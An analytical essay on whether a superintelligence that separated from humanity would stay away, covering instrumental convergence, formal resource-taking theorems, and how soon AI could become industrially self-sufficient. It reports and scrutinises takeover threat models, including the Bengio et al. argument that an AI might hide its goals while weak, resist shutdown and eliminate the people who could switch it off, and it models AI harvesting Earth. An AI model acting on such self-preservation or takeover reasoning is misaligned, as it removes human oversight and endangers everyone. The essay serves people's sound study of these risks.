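# Would a superintelligence that separated from human affairs stay away?

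## What would it mean for a superintelligence to separate from human affairs?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. Most people who write about how such a system would treat humanity expect it to either destroy people or serve them, but a few expect it to withdraw. A system that withdrew would run its own economy on its own hardware, somewhere people do not live, while human life went on more or less as before. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber have both forecast such a departure, and in early 2025 a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong tried to explain why it would last.

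Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares firmly oppose this idea. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, by consuming the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. They treat the scenarios in which people survive as niche. They disagree with the forecasters partly about whether a superintelligence would leave and partly about whether it would stay away. The forecasters say much less about whether it would stay away. This is a shortcoming, because a superintelligence that left for fifty years and then came back to take the oceans would also have separated.

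### Superintelligence, instrumental goals, indifference

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of AI and legal personality, also defines superintelligence as surpassing humans in nearly every important field. This breadth matters because a system that could prove theorems but not run a mine or mend a power line would have no means of leaving. It would lack self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to power, repair and reproduce their own hardware without human labour.

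An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to achieve something else, as most people want money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and security. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides it into two claims. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue those means. Thorstad disputes that the second follows from the first. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that wants some power also may not want enough to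 disempower humanity permanently.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much in general, since an observer often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence able to leave Earth on its own terms looks like such an agent. Scruples like those in Thorstad's bank example could still restrain it, but only if it has them.

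Indifference means placing no value, positive or negative, on what happens to humans. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines it formally. The paper divides the universe into regions, each region *i* in some state *s<sub>i</sub>*, and defines the agent's utility as the sum of a separate score *U<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)* for each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is constant. Its total utility would then be the same whether the people there were thriving, dead, or replaced by solar panels.

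An agent that is indifferent to your region, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense, doesn't value what happens there, but it may still have strong reasons to act there to further its goals elsewhere. This differs from the everyday sense, in which an indifferent neighbour is one who ignores you.

### Four kinds of distance

A superintelligence is separate from human affairs when it runs its own economy and infrastructure and has little or nothing to do with human ones. Separation can be partial. Forecasters tend to establish one kind of separation and assume the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

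Physical separation depends on where the hardware is. Elon University reproduces a prediction by a writer named Platt that robots will move some of their operations to the asteroid belt, where minerals are plentiful and nobody regulates pollution, noise or safety. The factories would then drop their products down to Earth, so the robots would still be working for humans despite the physical separation.

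Economic separation means that no goods, energy or labour pass between the superintelligence and humans. It does not require physical distance. For example, a superintelligence in a sealed installation on the ocean floor, with its own power supply and repair machines, could have no trade with a port a few kilometres above it.

Informational separation means that neither side learns about the other or communicates with it. A superintelligence could separate economically without separating informationally. The LessWrong post imagines one that does its main work elsewhere but monitors human developments with few resources. The reverse is also possible, since unattended machines could strip a seabed of metal that people wanted without communicating with anyone.

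Political separation means that neither side governs the other. *From Slaves to Synths?* questions whether the human legal order would remain sovereign over entities that plan and act far beyond human comprehension. Even if it did not, trade might continue. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an acquisitive superintelligence that can find it worthwhile to trade with humans on credit even without a common enforcer. Distance does not guarantee political separation. A superintelligence beyond Mars would still govern humans if it forbade certain kinds of computer on Earth.

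Economic separation is the core of the definition, and the other three kinds matter mostly because they affect how easily it could end. A superintelligence that still watches Earth will notice when something there becomes worth having, while one that has moved to another star and left no instruments here will notice late or not at all.

### Ways of coming back, and harm without coming back

Re-engagement is renewed contact after separation. It could take the form of trade, or of extraction, where the superintelligence takes matter, energy or territory. The superintelligence could also study humans and other living things. Schmidhuber, whose research includes a theory of artificial curiosity, expects some AIs to stay interested in life at least until they fully understand it. Policing would mean stopping humans from doing something, most obviously building a second superintelligence that could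 compete with the first. Aid could mean curing diseases or deflecting an asteroid, for example.

These have different motives, so an argument against one may not apply to the others. If the asteroids hold all the iron a superintelligence could want, it has less reason to dig up Earth, but as much reason as before to worry about what people are building.

A superintelligence that separated from human affairs could still harm life on Earth, even if neither side sought contact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the standard example: AIs that need ever more energy could capture all the light the Sun radiates, which would leave none for Earth and devastate organic life. The usual design for such a project is a Dyson swarm, a large number of collectors around the Sun that together take most of its light. The builders would not need to deal with humans, and might never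 have thought about them. Pollution on Earth from a sealed, self-sufficient industry would cause harm in the same way on a smaller scale.

If a superintelligence captured sunlight on its way to Earth for a purpose unrelated to Earth or its inhabitants, it makes more sense to call the loss to Earth a side effect than extraction. The border is fuzzy, because people already use that sunlight, and one could argue that capturing it is therefore extraction. Calling it a side effect also means accepting the uncomfortable consequence that a separation could be perfectly stable and still kill everyone.

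### Tipler and Schmidhuber

Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back." The essay is a short answer to a question about machines that think, which the online magazine Edge put to its contributors. Tipler argues that humans and AIs will have nothing to fight over, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He also argues that violence declines as technological civilisation advances. He takes this claim from the psychologist Steven Pinker but offers his own explanation, that science depends on a free and peaceful exchange of ideas. In his view, AIs will either come into existence as individuals with this scientific attitude and no tribal past, or fail to adapt to space.

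He uses an analogy to explain the "never look back" part. Humans originated in the East African Rift Valley, which he describes as now a terrible desert, and almost all of them left. He asks whether anyone wants to go back.

The analogy with early humans leaving the Rift Valley supports migration reasonably well, but it gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence would stay away. People live in the Rift Valley today, and palaeontologists have been returning for decades to dig up early humans. The argument from declining violence is weaker still, because Pinker's trend concerns human societies and Tipler gives no reason to think that a machine must be peaceable to work in a vacuum. Tipler also allows that AIs may take planets apart instead of settling them. He has the Moon and Mars in mind, but the amount of room in space only explains why AIs might start with Mars, and they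 would need some other reason to leave Earth intact afterwards.

The separation he describes is designed to be temporary. Any human who wants to can become a "download", a mind running as software, and join the expansion. Everyone left will eventually have to, because the ageing Sun will swallow the Earth.

Schmidhuber has been making a more careful case for years. He set it out in 2017 in an essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, and in a conference speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He was still lecturing on AI and the future of the universe in May 2026, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). He argues that space is hostile to humans but suitable for robots designed for it, and that it holds far more resources than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He therefore predicts that most AIs will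 lose interest in Earth, build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, transform the solar system, and fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

Earth does receive only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, about 4.5 parts in ten billion according to Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He reports that people who favour faster AI development commonly infer from the size of the solar system that superintelligences will leave Earth alone, and he rejects that inference.

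Schmidhuber gives two further reasons, which are in tension. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) argues that most AIs will have to go where most of the physical resources are in order to make more and bigger AIs, and that those that do not go "won't have an impact." In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that beings care mostly about others like themselves, with whom they can collaborate or compete. Politicians watch other politicians, just as frogs watch other frogs, so he expects superintelligent AIs to attend mostly to one another. He adds that people are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them.

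Builders pour concrete for car parks without checking for ants' nests, and their lack of interest in ants does not protect the ones underneath. Similarly, a superintelligence with no interest in humans would be less likely to campaign against them, but its activities could still harm them as a side effect. The selection argument covers only where most AIs will be. "Most" is Schmidhuber's own word, and he expects a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that physics and the availability of resources will decide which goals help AIs to multiply and dominate. That process does not obviously favour AIs that leave usable matter unused.

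In both men's forecasts, the superintelligence leaves Earth because it wants more resources. It would still want them after leaving, so something else has to keep it from coming back for the planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who mention Tipler, raise this problem. In their model, travelling to new regions is itself a convergent instrumental goal, and a powerful agent leaves the human region alone only if it values the state of that region, though even then the region may not be safe.

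### The "separation equilibrium"

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a LessWrong post from early 2025 by the user mkualquiera, is the most developed version of the idea ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). In it, mkualquiera claims that human and AI economies will gradually separate and continue in parallel, to the point where later generations might feel that superintelligence never happened.

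The framework is a loose kind of topology, in which systems consist of regions and the connections along which things flow between them. A "singularity" is a place where the normal rules break down and flows become one-way, and an "island" is a region that has lost most of its connections. According to mkualquiera, singularities create islands. A superintelligence would be a singularity in the economy, and the human economy would become an island.

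The proposed mechanism begins with value flowing one way. Capital, talent and computing power go into AI, and what comes out never returns to human markets in a form that people recognise. This is an assertion, and it may not support the case for separation. A commenter pointed out that if the superintelligence also values the things people use, a one-way flow would drain them away from people. mkualquiera conceded that this would be competition, not separation, but said it was unlikely.

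Another argument for separation is that AI firms would transact too fast, and in ways too complex, for a human to take part. This explains why people could not hold jobs or make deals inside such an economy, but not why the AI economy would stop dealing with the human one. A high-frequency trading firm, for example, trades in microseconds but still buys electricity from a utility that bills it monthly.

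In the post's scenario, the two economies then come to need different resources. The post gives the goods a superintelligence would want joke names such as "hyperwaffles" and says they are meant to be incomprehensible, but a placeholder cannot show that the goods need no iron or sunlight. In the comments, mkualquiera argues that higher intelligence values different things, as humans value love and internet memes while bacteria value carbon, but humans need carbon too. Another commenter observed that satisfying people's higher tastes has historically taken an enormous amount of farming and strip-mining. A better argument in the replies is that Earth makes up only about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy, so people would need to be only slightly harder to take apart than everything else to delay being taken apart themselves. Such a delay is a weaker result than a lasting equilibrium.

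In the last step, a superintelligence that has become powerful enough can cut its links to the economy it came from and become causally independent of it. The post treats this step as crucial but supports it only with analogies. One is with black holes that evaporate and so sever their connection to our universe, but on the standard account an evaporating black hole returns its energy to its surroundings as radiation. The other is with eukaryotic cells, the complex cells of animals and plants, which supposedly left their ancestors behind to live by new rules. Biologists trace those cells to one microbe taking up residence inside another, and their descendants still eat bacteria, host them and catch diseases from them. Even better analogies would not show that a superintelligence able to cut its links would have a motive to do so.

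To mkualquiera's credit, the comments include a list of conditions under which the model would fail. Separation breaks down if the superintelligence runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives. It breaks down if some irreplaceable resource exists only in human hands. And it breaks down if the superintelligence's goals specifically require consuming things that humans value. mkualquiera thinks all of these unlikely, but the early shortage looks more like the default. Any superintelligence that humans build will start out on Earth, running on human chips and human electricity, with the asteroids a long way off. The open question is how long that phase lasts, and mkualquiera does admit that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that the model describes an end state without a path to it. (The post also recommends agreements with the superintelligence and warns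 against forcing it to stay inside the human economy.)

The post doesn't show that separation is an equilibrium, which in economics and game theory means a situation that nobody can gain by leaving. Showing this would require saying what each party would get by ending the separation.

### A test for staying away

Let *G* be what a superintelligence would gain from contact with Earth and its people, *C* what the contact would cost it, and *V* the value it places on leaving humans alone. It stays away while

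*G* < *C* + *V*.

When *G* is larger than *C*, the superintelligence gives up the difference by leaving Earth and its people alone. If Earth's matter were worth 100 units to it and it lost 5 units in taking that matter, it would give up 95 units by leaving Earth alone, and would hold back only if *V* were above 95.

The formula does not include the size of the rest of the universe. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI has reason to harvest the biosphere if it holds more energy than it takes to extract. This is true even though the Sun holds more, because the AI can harvest both. Abundant resources elsewhere can still affect *C*, because while a superintelligence has few machines, each one it sends to Earth is one fewer in the asteroid belt. This effect shrinks once the machines copy themselves.

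For an indifferent superintelligence, *V* is zero, and only the trouble and risk of coming back protect people. A small positive *V* might be enough if restraint requires little sacrifice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently dominant AI could secure humanity's survival while giving up almost nothing, but would have to care at least a little to do so. Caring can also favour contact, because a superintelligence that is fond of people may count curing them of cancer as a gain, which raises *G*.

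If AI systems pass up resources belonging to others when taking them would be easy and nobody would notice, that is evidence of a positive *V* and so of a separation that could last. Holding off only while taking is difficult is evidence against a lasting separation, because taking should become easier for a superintelligence as its technology improves.

The argument so far concerns one agent at one moment. Separation is stable only if the inequality holds for every agent able to act, at all times, which is a far harder condition to meet. Suppose a hundred superintelligences leave, and each has a 1% chance of ever finding a good enough reason to return. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them returns is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If all hundred are copies of one system and reason alike, it could be close to 99%. Whether the agents decide independently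 or alike matters more than the exact figure for any single agent.

Humans could also end the separation, by building a rival or mining the asteroid belt. The separation is stable only if *G* is well below *C* + *V*. If *G* is only just below, a stray probe, a misread signal or a slightly better engine could reverse the inequality.

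## Could a superintelligence live without human industry?

A superintelligence that starts out on human chips and electricity can't separate from human affairs until it is self-sufficient. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The "population" includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

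No AI system can run without human industry yet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when one will. But Lee did not dispute Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people.

### From quartz to a working processor

Advanced chips are among the hardest things on the list to make, so they are a good test case. A processor starts as quartz, which miners dig up. Furnaces and chemical plants turn it into very pure silicon, and other plants grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers. Machines do most of the heavy work, but people operate, inspect and mend them. Lee points out that the last one per cent of such work ties people to particular places. If some material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robot gets stuck.

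Next, a fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto the wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines for it. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post on why a superintelligence would need people, collects second-hand figures that give a fair idea of the scale. Inside each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, to produce the light. ASML spent over €6 billion and 17 years developing the technology and relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A fab that uses the machines costs $20–40 billion, takes three to five years to build, and needs millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day.

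Lee thinks fabs have probably automated most of their routine work already but still need people because machines break. After the wafers leave the fab, packaging plants cut them up, connect the chips to memory and test them. Technicians install the finished processors in data centres and replace the ones that fail, while other crews maintain the cooling equipment and power lines.

Some of the necessary knowledge is not written down. According to *The Silicon Leash*, more than 90% of the Taiwanese company TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50% at Samsung, even though Samsung has the same ASML machines and a comparable research budget. The post attributes the gap to tricks that engineers pick up over years, such as adjusting for a tool that runs slightly hot. It concludes that a superintelligence would depend on cooperative humans for at least 10 to 20 years.

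That seems too confident. Samsung's trouble shows how slowly one human company learns another's methods, and a superintelligence should learn faster. Cotra expects AI systems to pick up much of this knowledge before any separation, because automating the work is profitable and companies will train AI to do it. Where they don't, she thinks a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error in a chip factory is slow for anyone, because each wafer takes weeks or months to process.

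The breadth of the supply chain may be a bigger obstacle than its most difficult step. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. The firm that makes a fab's light-sensitive chemicals also sells to makers of cars and medical devices, and *The Silicon Leash* argues that the firm would stop making the chemicals if those customers disappeared. A superintelligence that wanted only chips might still have to run most of an industrial economy to get them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do the thousands of upstream jobs that nobody has a reason to automate one by one.

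### Survival, repair and reproduction

A data centre that could get no new chips would run for years on the ones it had. If it lost its grid connection, it would run only until its generators ran out of fuel. It is therefore useful to distinguish three degrees of self-sufficiency.

- **Survival:** AI systems could keep their existing hardware running for a month without human help. They would need automatic control of power and cooling, and some luck with storms.
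- **Repair:** Robots could also replace failed chips, pumps and transformers, and mend one another, for as long as the spare parts lasted.
- **Reproduction:** AI systems could rebuild the whole chain, including the mines, fabs and robot factories. This is Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency.

Only reproduction would support a lasting separation, because a system capable only of repair would have to come back for parts.

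Even a system that could leave might not gain by leaving. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that AI could cross in any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can produce something without humans, however inefficiently. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner makes a strong program play worse.

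A superintelligence that had reached adequacy but not supremacy in producing AI hardware could separate from people, but it would produce less without them. Unless it had another reason to leave, it would do better to keep working with people until it reached supremacy. Cotra thinks that by then AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

### How soon could robots do the work?

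Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are judgements about reproduction. Neither writer gives a date for survival or repair, though Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people.

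Much of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that poor control software is the main reason robots are not very useful yet. Lee thinks that robots also have far worse hands than humans do and break too often. Six years ago he wrote about a simple delivery robot that seemed about to become common, but it is still not common today.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes a view closer to Cotra's. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that crude hardware can do skilled work under good control. Binder also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But the robot would have to last for a thousand hours of work, and Lee worries that it might have to go back to the factory after one week because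 a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Binder then estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He treats robots and chips as goods that the economy produces for itself, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth. He then applies a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which this economy could grow. Its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy has few useful robots, so overall production would take several years to double for the first time.

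Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needed humans, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but even after growing twentyfold, the economy would still stop without people. Lee expects a similar division of work, with machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person carrying the parts to them.

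Building up a supply of robots would also take time. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can do little useful work. If a leap in capability set off huge demand at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

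The tightest bottleneck in making humanoid robots is the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers and at least as many staff. This estimate mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production later. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Factories like these could supply them within a few years, but people would have to build the factories first.

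A superintelligence might also bypass this industry. Cotra thinks it could invent bacteria-like microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody knows how to put a firm limit on this possibility, so Lee's figure of fifty years is less reassuring than it seems.

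### Computing in orbit

Tipler and Schmidhuber expect AI to move into space, and companies have begun to put a few AI chips there. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and trained a small model on it in orbit. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its own AI chips, with about the computing power of one server. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. Starcloud's next satellite, planned for January 2027, should generate about 8 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as its first, according to the Russian-language report *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026).

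The main attraction of data centres in space is sunlight. Beals (2025) writes in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's announcement of the project, that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as on the ground. Cooling is difficult because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the hardware has to radiate it. An ideal radiator sheds *σT*<sup>4</sup> watts per square metre of surface, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *σ* is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, that is about 460 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need more than a square kilometre of radiator panels emitting from both faces, which would be enormous but physically possible.

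Launch cost is a more immediate obstacle. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts it at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. Google thinks orbital AI clusters could become feasible around 2035 if the price falls to roughly $200 per kilogram.

SpaceX plans a much larger system called Starmind, with up to a million data-centre satellites. About 17,000 satellites operate today. The US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026, but the approval covers only certain radio links. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that SpaceX could lose it by failing to have one satellite working by 2033 or all of them by 2040. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants 30 launches a day of its Starship rocket by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year. According to *The heart of Starmind*, the company's record is 165 launches in a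 year, and the first Starmind satellite is expected to go up in 2027.

Survival is easier in orbit than on the ground because a satellite in sunlight needs neither fuel deliveries nor a grid, but repair is harder because technicians can't easily reach the hardware. The L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX has promised a sensible precaution: it will release its satellites at low altitude and check that they work before raising them.

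Computers in orbit are no closer to reproducing themselves than computers on the ground, and so far they still depend economically on Earth. The chips, solar panels and rockets all come from Earth, and CNA's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at $2.3 billion in latest funding* reports that Starcloud is building its satellite factory in Woodinville, Washington. Nvidia, which is designing the Starmind computers with SpaceX, expects them to serve applications on Earth.

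### The period before departure

The first self-sufficient AI industry would therefore probably be on Earth, and it might have to grow a great deal before it could leave. One commenter on mkualquiera's post doubted that people would survive this stage. The commenter suggested that a maturing superintelligence might blot out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain computing power, then use that power to learn how to manage without wrecking biospheres. mkualquiera did not dispute this, and agreed that nobody should build a superintelligence on purpose. The only reassurance mkualquiera offered was that an early system might foresee the separation and therefore be less dangerous. This isn't very reassuring, since a system that expects to leave the Earth has less reason to protect it.

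Ordinary growth could do the damage even without a plan to block the Sun. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, industrial output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in step with output and came from nuclear or fossil fuels, the waste heat would reach about 20,000 terawatts, roughly a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. This is not a forecast, because Binder's model assumes that technology stands still, and he doesn't expect it to for that long. But a superintelligence that departed after such growth might leave Earth too hot for people.

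The amount of industry a superintelligence would need on Earth before it could leave depends on the smallest package that could reproduce itself elsewhere. If a few tonnes of machinery could land on an asteroid and build everything else from local materials, a superintelligence could leave early and do little harm. Cotra's microscopic machines might make that possible. Present technology is far from this, since ASML alone depends on thousands of suppliers.

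### Would independence make conflict less likely?

A superintelligence might want independence for its own safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that self-preservation is a likely instrumental goal, because an AI can achieve almost any goal more reliably if nobody switches it off. The people who supply an AI with power and chips can switch it off, so it may be rational for the AI to end its dependence on them and then prevent them from disabling it in some other way, in the extreme case by eliminating them. While it was still weak, the AI could hide its goals or strike a deal with people, but Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only until the AI could take over.

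A superintelligence that made its own power and chips in the asteroid belt would have no reason to fear a strike or people cutting off its electricity. This independence would remove some motives for conflict, but others could remain. People might still be able to attack it or build a rival, and they would still be living on a planet made of matter it could use.

Self-sufficiency affects both sides of the test for staying away, *G* < *C* + *V*. It lowers *G*, the gain from contact, when the contact is trade for human labour. It also lowers *C*, the cost of contact, when the contact is violent, because a war that wrecked human industry would no longer wreck the superintelligence's own supplies. If the superintelligence wants land or metal, *G* stays the same while *C* falls, so taking them becomes more attractive. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about animals. A predator can't hunt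 its prey to extinction without losing its food, but an invasive species that doesn't need the native species often displaces them.

Dependence is an imperfect safeguard too. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, it doesn't directly need the other eight billion people, although those workers need farmers and doctors. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. But they couldn't kill everyone without destroying themselves. Independence would remove that restraint. It would also settle quarrels over power and labour, but for an indifferent superintelligence, the loss of the restraint seems to matter more.

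### Signs of approaching self-sufficiency

Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it still needs, and track that number each year. A fall in the number would matter well before it reached zero, because once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough to sustain a takeover. She expects a confusing period in which robots are everywhere and nobody is sure whether the remaining human workers are replaceable.

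Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their number, cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the new machines were humanoid, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation as evidence, and would also track improvements in robotic hands. Evidence about how much chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge could come from a chip factory that ran for a year without anyone going inside, or from one in a new country that matched TSMC's results without trainers from Taiwan.

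The number of satellites in orbit is little evidence that a superintelligence could live in space without human industry, because human industry builds and launches them. A satellite that robots repaired in orbit with parts made there would be better evidence, and a working processor made from asteroid material would be better still.

None of these signs would show that a separation would last. To judge that, observers would have to see where AI-run industry expanded once it no longer needed people. If it built in deserts or in orbit even though farmland was cheaper and nobody could stop it from taking the land, that would be evidence for a lasting separation, while taking the farmland would be evidence against one.

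## If resources are plentiful elsewhere, would it leave Earth's alone?

Once AI systems could run their own industry in space, they would have the whole solar system to work with. Earth makes up about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and receives an even smaller share of the Sun's light. Many people who expect a superintelligence to leave humans alone rely on figures like these.

The best version of the argument is that resources elsewhere are easier to exploit as well as more plentiful. An asteroid has hardly any gravity, so lifting metal off it takes almost no energy. A solar panel in the right orbit is always in sunlight. Nobody lives in the asteroid belt who could object. A superintelligence with a limited number of machines would therefore do better to put the next one almost anywhere other than Earth.

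The mass figure is misleading, though, because more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass is the Sun, which is mostly hydrogen and very hard to mine. Earth holds about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. The whole asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expects the robot factories to go, has about a 2,500th of Earth's mass. A superintelligence that wanted a lot of iron could use up the asteroids and still want more.

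More basically, the abundance of resources elsewhere only affects what a superintelligence would take first. If it can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as Soares argues, then whether it takes Earth's resources depends on whether they are worth more to it than what it would use up in taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked this out formally for a simple kind of agent.

### Cheap lunches

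In their model, an agent chooses an action in each region of the universe at every step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there, which can include tools and technology as well as energy and matter. Actions may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and it follows whichever plan gives that state the highest score.

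Let one region be Earth, and let the agent be indifferent to it. The agent then has only one reason to act on Earth, which is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it borrows resources, returns them all and brings in something new. Their example is building solar panels, which costs energy at first and later repays it. (Their definition is stricter than the example, since every step has to return what it borrowed. The panels qualify only if a step is long enough to include the repayment.)

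Under Theorem 1, if some best plan leaves enough resources idle to start an operation on Earth that would return at least what it used, then at least one best plan takes something from Earth. Another plan that leaves Earth alone might score just as well, though. Theorem 2 adds the assumption that Earth's resources would let the agent reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them. Every best plan then takes something from Earth.

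Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares to some extent. Let *u* be the best score it can reach outside Earth without Earth's resources, and *u′* the score it could reach there with them. Let *Δ* be the difference in score between the states of Earth that it likes most and least. Every best plan takes something from Earth if

*u′* − *u* > *Δ*.

Suppose Earth's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere from 1,000 to 1,003. The agent takes them if *Δ* is 2, but if *Δ* is 5, the theorem doesn't apply and the agent may or may not take them. So Earth can be safe only if the agent values what happens there at least as much as what Earth's resources would add to its score elsewhere. This is another form of the test *G* < *C* + *V*, where *u′* − *u* is the gain after costs and *Δ* is the most that *V* could be.

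Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the conclusion obvious. The theorems are useful because they show what anyone arguing from abundance must prove, which is that Earth's resources would add nothing worth the trouble. But the theorems conclude only that the agent takes something, which is weak, since a single solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy all three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a more specific example to show an agent taking everything in a region.

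### A universe of six bits

In the model, called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks it as used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s in each region, multiplied by the weight it gives that region.

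Take two regions of three cells each. Humans live in region H, which starts as 1 0 1, and they like it that way. Region A starts as 0 0 0 and has a weight of 1. The agent begins with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it can burn one cell of A to turn another into a 1, so it scores 1 from A. If it burns all three cells of H, it can turn all of A into 1s and score 3. The best plan changes as the agent gives more weight to H:

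| Weight on H | H ends as | A ends as | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 7 |

The agent never leaves H as it was. At a weight of 0.4, it values H at no more than 1.2 (three cells at 0.4 each) but gains 2 elsewhere by burning it, so Theorem 3 applies. At 0.8, it values H at up to 2.4 and the theorem no longer applies, but it still burns the middle cell, which holds a 0, because it places no value on 0s. At a weight of 2, it uses energy from A on H and replaces a 0 that people liked with a 1.

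The same example can test the abundance argument if we add a thousand more regions like A, full of 0s that the agent wants to turn into 1s. If the agent is indifferent to H, it can now score 1,501 without burning H and 1,503 by burning it. H is still worth 2 points to the agent, even though it has shrunk from half of the universe to about 0.1%.

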